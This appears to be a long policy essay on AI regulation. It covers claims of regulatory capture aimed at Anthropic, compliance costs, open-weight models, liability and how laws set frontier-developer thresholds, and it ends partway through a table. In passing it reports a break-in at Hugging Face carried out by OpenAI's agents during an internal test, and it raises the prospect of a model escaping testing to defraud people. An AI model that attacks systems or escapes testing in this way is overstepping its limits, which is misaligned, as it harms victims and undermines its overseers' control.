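
In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Self-citation was common in every kind of organization. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of those examined, made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. That seems right, but citations don't reflect the developers' biggest advantage, which is their unpublished knowledge of their own models. They can share this knowledge with officials in private, so a company could be an official's main source of information even if its public comment cites nothing.

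The study also couldn't measure influence, because many of the proposals hadn't yet led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite research on other industries that compared comments with final rules, some of which found that businesses have disproportionate influence. They also cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may mention a company's comment mainly to protect itself in court.

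None of the three studies shows that industry action changed an AI policy. Anthropic's role in the amendments to California's SB 1047 is better evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish capture, because people who wanted the bill to work still disagree about whether the amendments improved it, and the bill never became law.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026. As Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, summarizes it, Anthropic uses fear to win stringent rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. For this to be capture, five things would have to be true:

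1. Anthropic exaggerates the risks of AI.
2. Its warnings lead governments to adopt strict rules.
3. The rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.
4. Anthropic intends this.
5. The rules leave the public worse off.

The first premise matters less than it might seem from the argument over Anthropic's sincerity, because a company could exploit a real danger, and exaggerated warnings could still lead to a useful law. But if the risks are about as large as Anthropic says, the fifth premise becomes much harder to defend.

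The second premise has little support so far. The state laws that Anthropic endorsed are modest, and the best-documented change it won made a strict bill, SB 1047, milder. Sacks could answer that the strategy hasn't had time to work, but his claim of capture would then be a prediction.

On the third, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has favored exempt companies below some level of revenue or training expenditure, or apply only to the most advanced models. This answers the concern well for start-ups, but less well for Anthropic's closest competitors. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already makes heavy use of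 outside evaluators, so it is reasonable to suspect this of a law requiring them. Amodei also says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, but whether a rule does so depends on its details.

There is little evidence of intent. Gavin Baker, another investor, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense," though Sacks noted that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it. A disputed, secondhand remark can't show why Anthropic supports a particular bill. Internal emails about which competitors a bill would hurt would be much stronger evidence.

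Sacks says the most about the fifth premise, arguing that an AI regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. He also considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize." The R Street Institute likewise warns that regulating AI risk creates a large risk of capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, and that the general law on fraud, injury and contracts can already deal with most new harms.

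Kahn answers that regulated industries still compete. San Francisco has strict rules for restaurants, yet it has more than 3,000 of them. He concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but argues that the public is still better off with food safety laws. The comparison is somewhat weak, because a city with thousands of restaurants can lose a few with little effect, while there are only a handful of frontier developers.

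California's lawsuit against OpenAI lends some support to Dickinson's approach, because it relies on a general law about business practices. But the state sued only after the break-in at Hugging Face. General law works best when a court can compensate the victims afterwards, so it is poorly suited to a disaster that kills thousands of people.

### Whether capture explains calls for a pause

The economist Alex Tabarrok has said that regulatory capture doesn't explain support for a pause in AI development. In George Stigler's theory of regulation, companies wanted rules that let them sell more or charge more. A company that stops developing its main product gives up future sales. Many supporters of a pause also own no part of an AI company and would gain nothing from protecting one.

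The remark is convincing about those outside supporters and about a complete halt, but less convincing about a partial pause that the leading company helps to design. If the law stopped developers from training better models but let them keep selling existing ones, the company with the best model would keep its lead and save billions of dollars on research. Competitors in other industries have sometimes agreed to limit output for similar reasons. Judging a company's motives would therefore require looking at the terms it asked for, such as whether the pause would also restrict sales of its current models and whether it would let weaker competitors catch up first.

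### The charge that capture keeps rules weak

Sacks's critics can answer his accusation by pointing out that an industry that wants to avoid regulation gains from persuading people that any regulation is a plot by large companies. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests. They cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders later helped fund Leading the Future.

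Corrosive capture fits the industry's record better than the older kind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, acknowledges that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. They have lobbied against rules much more often, and both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became weaker before the governors signed them.

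Those changes satisfy part of Carpenter and Moss's second step, because the policies moved towards what much of the industry wanted. The other steps are harder to show, because it isn't clear how much the lobbying contributed to either change, and someone who thinks AI auditing is too immature to be useful could say that California improved SB 53 by dropping mandatory audits. The accusation of corrosive capture is more plausible than Sacks's because the rules have at least moved in the expected direction, but neither has been proved.

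Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom might try to sway a central regulator. If lawyers persuaded it to ban accurate, cheap legal advice from AI, the public would lose in much the way Stigler described, and AI companies would be harmed too.

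### Four cases

The result of this test depends on what a company asks for and what would have happened otherwise. In each of these invented cases, the company is a frontier developer that spends $40 billion a year.

Suppose a frontier developer asks for yearly safety audits of every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on training. Five companies qualify, including the developer, and each audit costs $20 million. Start-ups pay nothing, so the rule doesn't keep them out. It could still be capture if the developer already pays for such audits, the other four don't, and the audits make nobody safer. Investigators would first need to find out whether auditors discover problems that the companies had missed or hidden. If they do, and the benefits exceed the cost, the law serves the public and the developer's motives don't matter. Otherwise, to establish capture, investigators would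 need each company's extra costs, the developer's internal discussion of those costs, and evidence that legislators would have rejected the audits without its support.

**A rule for everyone.** The developer asks for a $2 million license for anybody who trains or modifies an AI model. It could easily afford the fee, but many start-ups and university laboratories would have to stop. This case is the closest of the four to Stigler's theory. Whether it is capture depends mainly on whether small models are dangerous enough to justify the license. Some might be, such as a specialized model that helped people design pathogens, so independent tests of small models would be important evidence. Earlier drafts of the bill would be too, particularly if an exemption for small developers disappeared after the developer lobbied against it. Closures alone would not show capture, because useful safety rules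 can also drive out small companies, as the banking reforms did.

Suppose a developer fights every safety bill in a state, and none passes. Before its campaign against one bill, 60 of 100 legislators publicly support it, but only 45 vote for it. That would be good evidence of influence if nothing else had changed and the 15 who switched gave the developer's arguments as their reason. Calling it capture would also require showing that the bill would have done more good than harm, perhaps from the experience of a neighboring state that passed it. A pattern over several bills would be more persuasive than one defeat. Carpenter and Moss think that weakening regulation through elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency, because voters can remove the legislators.

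A developer can capture regulation by replacing a strong rule with a weak one. In a hypothetical case, a state law prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $30 million, for a net benefit of $70 million. The developer drafts a federal law that preempts the state law, prevents $20 million of harm and costs $5 million. Its net benefit of $15 million looks worthwhile compared with having no law, but the public is $55 million a year worse off than under the state law. Carpenter and Moss compare a captured rule with what would exist without it, which here is the state law. By that standard this is strong capture, even though the federal law does some good and the developer can truthfully say that it supported regulation.

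Investigators could compare the developer's draft with the final text, and find out who asked for the preemption clause and whether Congress would have passed a stronger law without the developer's help. They would also need to know how well the state law worked. If fifty states had imposed conflicting tests, replacing them with one modest rule might have been an improvement. Congress hasn't displaced any state AI laws, so investigators have no real American example to try this on yet.

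## Whether frontier developers should have separate rules

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois impose legal duties on frontier developers that don't apply to other AI developers. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies. The best reason to treat these companies differently is that only they can test and change the most capable models before those models affect anyone else. Exempting smaller companies keeps the cost down, but it doesn't solve the problems posed by growing companies, models that anyone can download and developers in other countries.

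### The case for separate rules

Dean Ball opposes a central government regulator for AI, but in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* he too wants policy to focus on the frontier, because new capabilities appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, also concludes that frontier systems seem powerful enough to need tailored rules alongside rules on how people use AI.

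That argument depends on how dangerous the models are, which people dispute, but the argument about who can prevent harm depends on it much less. Ball lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as making a model resist attempts to get around its safeguards and giving it to the government for testing before release. He also imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police could investigate each fraud, but the developer might be able to block the technique once for everyone. A duty to do so would be worthwhile even if fraud were the worst thing the model could help with.

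Frontier developers can also afford to do more. When critics said New York's RAISE Act would be hard on smaller companies, Mowshowitz replied in *RTFB* that these "smaller" companies were large ones spending $100 million on training, and that compliance would add a tiny fraction to their costs. A company isn't obliged to do safety tests just because it is rich, but a rich company can't object that useful tests would ruin it.

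A regulator with 50 specialists could assign ten to each of five companies. With 500 companies, it would have one specialist for every ten companies. Ball thinks the law can deal with a few frontier companies without a massive increase in the government's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Either plan needs money from Congress, which hasn't properly funded even the bureau that enforces chip export controls, though both parties support the controls.

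The last argument for separate rules is that they would spare small companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. Critics of regulation also want such exemptions. David Sacks wrote in October 2026 that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Much of the dispute is therefore about which companies the rules should cover and what duties they should impose, more than about whether frontier developers should have separate rules at all.

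### What compliance costs

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every covered company $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
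| Just above the line | $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| Just below the line | $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% | 0 |

The exemption saves the start-up from a cost that might well have put it out of business. But a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on $10 million in costs for $2 million in added revenue. That would hardly deter a company that expects to double in size next year, though a slower-growing one might try to stay below the threshold. The company just above the threshold also pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does, and it may be the leader's most promising new competitor.

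A legislature could phase the cost in, for example by charging 2% of revenue above $500 million until the charge reached $10 million. A company with revenue of $501 million would then owe $20,000. That works for a fee, but a company can't do a fraction of an audit, so for most duties the legislature would have to add requirements in stages. SB 53 does some of this. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that all frontier developers have to publish a report when they release a new model, while other provisions apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

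Phasing in costs does not help if the dangerous model is a start-up's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are abrupt.

Estimates of actual compliance costs are mostly well below $10 million, but they are poor. The US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule under Biden's executive order would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three trade groups called this much too low. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage that economists used to assess California privacy rules, 333 hours would cost about $33,500. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year instead.

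Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the work that the Commerce rule would take in its first year, and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* used the same method for the RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At the lawyer's wage, even 2,810 hours would cost only about $280,000, or less than 0.06% of $500 million in revenue. These hours are guesses generated by language models and don't come from any company's accounts. Official estimates can be just as unreliable. A review by Congress's auditors found one agency estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

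European figures are no better for this purpose. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, but that estimate dates from 2021, before the Act included duties for general-purpose models.

The estimates for the American rules mainly cover paperwork. Outside audits and better security would cost more, and delay could cost even more. If a new model would raise the leader's revenue by 10%, waiting a month for approval would cost it about $167 million, nearly 17 times the compliance bill. Sacks's complaint about queues is therefore more serious than the complaint about paperwork, at least for rules that require approval. Delay doesn't favor large companies the way fixed costs do, although a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

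### How the leaders could still gain

Andreessen Horowitz often speaks for start-ups in this debate. The firm's Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while start-ups can't. He adds in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that a small company has to take people away from building and selling its product to comply.

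An exemption for smaller developers addresses most of this, yet Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network opposed Illinois's SB 315, which applies only to the very largest developers, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The firm may fear that legislators will later lower the threshold or that the start-ups it funds will outgrow the exemption.

Sacks objected that the bill Anthropic drafted treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." That is an exaggeration, since most technology companies don't train large models. But at $2 per chip-hour, such a training run costs only about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Safety advocates also attacked the bill, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise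 it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing for could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more credible than a competitor's because he would probably profit from an oligopoly as a shareholder, though he also invests in other technology companies.

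Official approval could help the leading developers even if the law exempted every start-up. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a model that government testers have reviewed and a cheaper one from an exempt company. The hospital's lawyers may insist on the reviewed model. The exempt company would then have to volunteer for the review to win the contract, and would be back to paying 20% of its revenue. Governments could reduce this problem by subsidizing tests for small companies. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Andreessen Horowitz proposes something similar, a national institute that would offer start-ups computing power and tools for evaluating models.

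### Open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

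More than 200 companies and organizations signed a letter in defense of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and open-source groups such as Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the five US frontier developers that hadn't.

The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms." That standard works well for harms people can repair but badly for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the developer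 couldn't recall the weights after the harm had been demonstrated.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which put the letter together, sells more chips when there are more models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Developers of closed models benefit when governments scrutinize open ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

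Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models would be exempt. He also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where developing a defense can take years. Masnick (2026) counters in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic merely wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

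Who is right depends largely on what the duty requires. An open-weight developer can test a model before release just as a closed one can. But it can't monitor everyone who downloads the model or withdraw it afterwards, so a law that required either would in effect ban open release of the models it covered. The AI Alliance, a coalition of open-source developers, objected to the RAISE Act on related grounds. It said the act would require developers to assess an indefinite range of later uses, including smaller models that others distilled from theirs, and would shrink the market to a few proprietary models.

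A fairer rule might apply the same danger threshold to open and closed models but test open ones with their safeguards removed, since users can easily remove them. Testers should also ask how much a release adds to what people can already do. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) recommended this comparison, usually called marginal risk, in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*. They came from AI companies, universities and civil society, and they agreed that there was no compelling evidence at the time that any major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have, though models are far more capable now. By this measure, the first release of a dangerous capability matters most, because a second open model with the same abilities adds much less.

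### Foreign developers

American law can bind a Chinese company that sells its models in the United States, but an American can download Kimi K3 without buying anything from its developer. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests making customers responsible too. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose their size, training data, test results and known risks. Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that job applicants may legally work. Foreign developers would need to register to reach those customers, and the government could quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

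New York already has part of this. Its RAISE Act created a registration program for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that it downloads only for internal use. Criminals would ignore the register, so it has much the same weakness that Amodei sees in a ban.

Amodei concludes that testing has to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because they threaten China as well. Without such an agreement, separate rules for American companies don't cover foreign models, which matters more as those models catch up. As long as American developers stay ahead, most new capabilities would still appear first in models the rules cover.

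### The comparison with banks

Regulators already supervise a few large banks more strictly than the rest. The biggest American banks must undergo stress tests, hold extra capital and plan for their own orderly failure, while small local banks have much simpler requirements. Ball thinks frontier developers will probably need a similar "macroprudential posture," meaning supervision that protects the whole system as well as each company's customers.

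Frontier developers resemble large banks in some important ways. A failure at either can hurt people who never did business with it, and there are few enough of each for regulators to watch them continuously. The reason for going easier on small developers is also similar to the reason for going easier on small banks, which is that the financial system can usually survive the loss of one.

Size is a worse guide to danger in AI than in banking. A bank's assets give a reasonable idea of how much damage its collapse would do, but an AI company's revenue is a poor measure of what its models can do. Even in banking, size thresholds miss some dangers. In 2018 Congress raised the level at which the strictest rules automatically apply from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors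 to prevent a wider panic. Extra capital can also absorb a bank's losses, but it could not undo a pandemic caused with the help of an AI model.

The biggest worry about copying bank regulation is that investors may come to see the supervised companies as too important to fail and expect the government to rescue them. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper about the danger of over-investment in AI, says that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026. Two of these are frontier developers, and the others supply computing power. If one of the five collapsed, its lenders, chip suppliers and power companies could suffer too.

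If the expectation of a rescue cut the interest rate on $50 billion of a company's debt by half a percentage point, the company would save $250 million a year, 25 times the compliance cost in the earlier example. Expecting a rescue might also lead it to take more risks. But most of this expectation would come from the company's size and connections, and a duty to publish safety tests doesn't promise anyone a rescue. Legislators could still say explicitly that being covered by the rules brings no financial support, though investors might not believe them, given what happened in 2023. Legislators could also require each developer to plan who would secure its weights and keep essential services running if it failed.

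### Rules for everyone, or for users

If every AI developer had the same duties, nobody would need to argue about thresholds, and no dangerous start-up would be exempt. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the act's sponsor compares the act to New York's data-security law, which lets the attorney general sue companies that protect customers' data poorly. But that law covers companies that handle consumer data whether or not they lead their industry, so the comparison supports a common minimum at least as well as it supports separate rules.

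Applying a rule to every developer makes sense when the rule costs little to follow, such as a ban on lying about a model's safety, but is wasteful when compliance is expensive. If 1,000 developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, the total would be $10 billion, mostly spent on models that couldn't cause a catastrophe.

Perault would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He points out that when someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Hadfield's comparison of general-purpose AI to electricity is better. Governments regulate electricity itself as well as the products that run on it. The Hugging Face break-in is also a problem for Perault's approach, because OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test, so there was no customer to punish.

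Rules on use aren't necessarily cheaper. Rinehart reports that California's economists estimated the first-year costs of the state's privacy rules at $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for requirements on automated decisions. Those rules could apply to tens of thousands of businesses. The 5,000 hours for the Commerce Department's frontier rule would cost about $500,000 at a lawyer's wage. The two sets of rules address different harms, so one can't replace the other. Perault would avoid much of the expense by enforcing existing laws after someone breaks them, but the police would again have to investigate 10,000 frauds a day.

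Andreessen Horowitz's position has become less absolute. Under its roadmap, a federal office would test models for national security risks, including the ability to evade human control. The roadmap would still require little of developers, mainly that they disclose a few facts such as who built a model, when they released it and what its intended uses are. Less powerful models would be exempt from this disclosure requirement.

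Many civil-society groups want rules on both AI developers and uses of AI. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the AI Now Institute and two other groups proposed banning some uses of AI, enforcing competition law and making companies prove that they had met safety requirements. In June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the Great American AI Act's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws. He told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," citing state laws on child safety and consumer protection. Separate rules for frontier developers are easier to defend if they add to such laws rather than replace them.

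### Liability after harm

Liability makes companies pay for the damage they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it without a regulator telling them how. Ball doubts it suits cases where customers misuse a model. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and AI has even more uses. He also notes that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But he accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, which is similar to what happened at Hugging Face the following year.

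Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. That is the most it would spend on prevention if it cared only about money. A start-up worth $50 million that ran the same risk would have an expected loss of $500,000.

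Liability therefore gives the smallest developers the least reason to be careful, which is a problem for a law that also exempts them from safety tests. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized harms, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. It would work roughly like this:

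1. The government sets a result, such as that a model must not make biological weapons easier to develop than existing tools do.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses and design tests and technical rules to achieve that result.
3. Each AI developer chooses a licensed regulator, pays it and follows its rules.
4. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the result and can withdraw their licenses if they aren't.

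Ball prefers a voluntary version in which developers that join get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. He expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency. He also thinks competition among these bodies would make it harder for any one interest group to control the rules. However, the legal protection would be another commercial advantage for companies that can afford certification.

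In Congress, the June draft of the Great American AI Act provided for independent verification organizations. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the text didn't seem to require companies to follow the organizations' recommendations, but an aide to Lori Trahan said the final bill would. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, praised Trahan's later FRONTIER Act in a press release on Capitol Releases and called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

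According to a California Assembly analysis, the audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have started only in 2030 because qualified auditors are scarce. There are also very few customers. If two regulators served four frontier developers, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income, giving it a strong reason to be lenient.

Judging the regulators would be even harder. If they supervised self-driving cars, the government could compare accident rates. But careful and careless regulators of frontier developers would have the same record on catastrophes until the first catastrophe. To tell them apart, the government would have to repeat some of their tests, which would require many of the specialists it had hoped to avoid hiring.

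## How the law decides who counts as a frontier developer

A law with separate duties for frontier developers needs a coverage threshold, a measurable way to tell them from other companies. California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, with heavier duties for companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union sets its threshold at a tenth of that compute and has no revenue test. A company below the threshold may have almost no duties, however capable its model is.

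People use the word "frontier" in two ways, so it doesn't settle where the law should draw the line. Toner and Fist ran workshops on the question in 2023, with technical help from staff at Microsoft and OpenAI. They distinguish models at the moving edge of what AI can do from models above a certain level of risk. A law about the moving edge should drop older models as newer ones overtake them, while a law about risk should keep covering a dangerous model even when it is years behind. A fixed compute threshold won't do either for long. No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden adopted that figure in 2023, and the largest training run with a public estimate is now more than nine times that size.

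### Regulating uses, models or companies

Use-based regulation attaches duties to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants. Officials have to decide which uses are risky and whether an AI system affected the result. For example, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required written risk plans for AI that had a "material impact" on someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed such a plan, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

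Model-based regulation attaches duties to models with a certain property. Officials have to measure that property, and they have nearly always chosen training compute.

Entity-based regulation attaches duties to companies, so officials mainly need a company's accounts to decide whether it is covered. American regulators treat banks and insurers largely this way, but approve medicines one product at a time. A manufacturer that gets careless doesn't usually make the pills it has already shipped more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because the safety of a widely used model depends on how its developer monitors and protects it day to day.

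The criteria for whom a law covers can also differ from what the law regulates. The three state laws define coverage by a model's compute and a company's revenue, but many of their duties concern the company's procedures, such as how it protects unreleased weights.

### The case against counting compute

Ball wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, before joining the White House science office. They accept that a law may use a rough proxy for danger, but think training compute is becoming a poor one.

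Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that came out shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full o1 in both subjects.

These models also perform better with more computing power to work through each question, which a count of training compute leaves out. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. If even a thousandth of that gain applied to a dangerous task, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform that task like one trained with 10^26.

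Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate its training text with an older model. The total is 20% over the threshold if generating the text counts and 20% under if it doesn't. The state laws count compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, but don't mention generated text. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include the compute used to generate it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about runs that fail and restart, experiments that achieve nothing, and models that keep learning after release.

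They worried that states would answer such questions differently, so a model could count as frontier in one state but not in another. That hasn't happened in the statutes so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois adopted the same two figures as California and New York. Regulators could still interpret the same words differently.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together. The last danger has looked more serious since the Hugging Face break-in, although the agents involved weren't running on small models.

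Applying the law to companies rather than to individual models also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using, and report separately before any especially risky decision.

The objections to using training compute as the test are convincing for models slightly behind the leading ones, but less so for the leading models, whose developers have kept increasing training compute. A developer with a model like GPT-6 Astra exceeds the threshold regardless of how failed training runs are counted.

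### A line at $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a rule that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research has to aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models with broad abilities comparable to those of a typical person. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to other amounts, and to counting only spending on compute.

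They expect legislators to have to change a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold. That is doubtful for the dollar figure itself, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing nearly as fast as the compute behind notable models. But an outdated spending threshold does less harm than an outdated compute threshold, because the price of 10^26 FLOP will probably fall until ordinary companies can afford it, while $1 billion a year will still be a lot of money.

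Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that evasion would be obvious because there are so few plausible frontier developers. A more ordinary problem is that the same chips can be used both to serve customers and to run experiments, so a company near the threshold would have some freedom in deciding how much of their cost to count as research.

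The biggest weakness is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They suggest separate rules for these companies if their number is manageable, and otherwise heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

### The exact tests

The definitions in SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, are almost identical to those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three cover a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The table also includes ARI's August 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

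| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The developer can contest the presumption; the Commission can designate smaller models |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | For heavier duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | None |
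| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year | A developer must meet both tests |
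| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion on frontier research, last year or planned for this year | Illustrative only |

The academics who advised California's governor after he vetoed SB 1047 recommended choosing a threshold to suit the rule's purpose. A threshold based on company size makes sense if the aim is to protect small businesses, and one based on test results makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. The academics also suggested asking how early a company could know it was covered, how easy the chosen quantity was to measure, and whether outsiders could check it.

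They advised against using compute alone, and thought it might work best as an easy first filter for companies that deserve a closer look. They also cautioned against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build an influential model, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 doesn't rely on compute alone for its heavier duties, but it adds a revenue test, which is the kind of general measure they had warned about. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a test based on spending on AI research, which partly avoids that criticism because it is specific to the industry.

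### Five invented developers

These companies are invented, but each resembles a kind of developer that exists or plausibly could. All except the trading firm offer their models in Europe and the three states.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on training | Yearly spending on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 9 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $8 billion | $15 billion |
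| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
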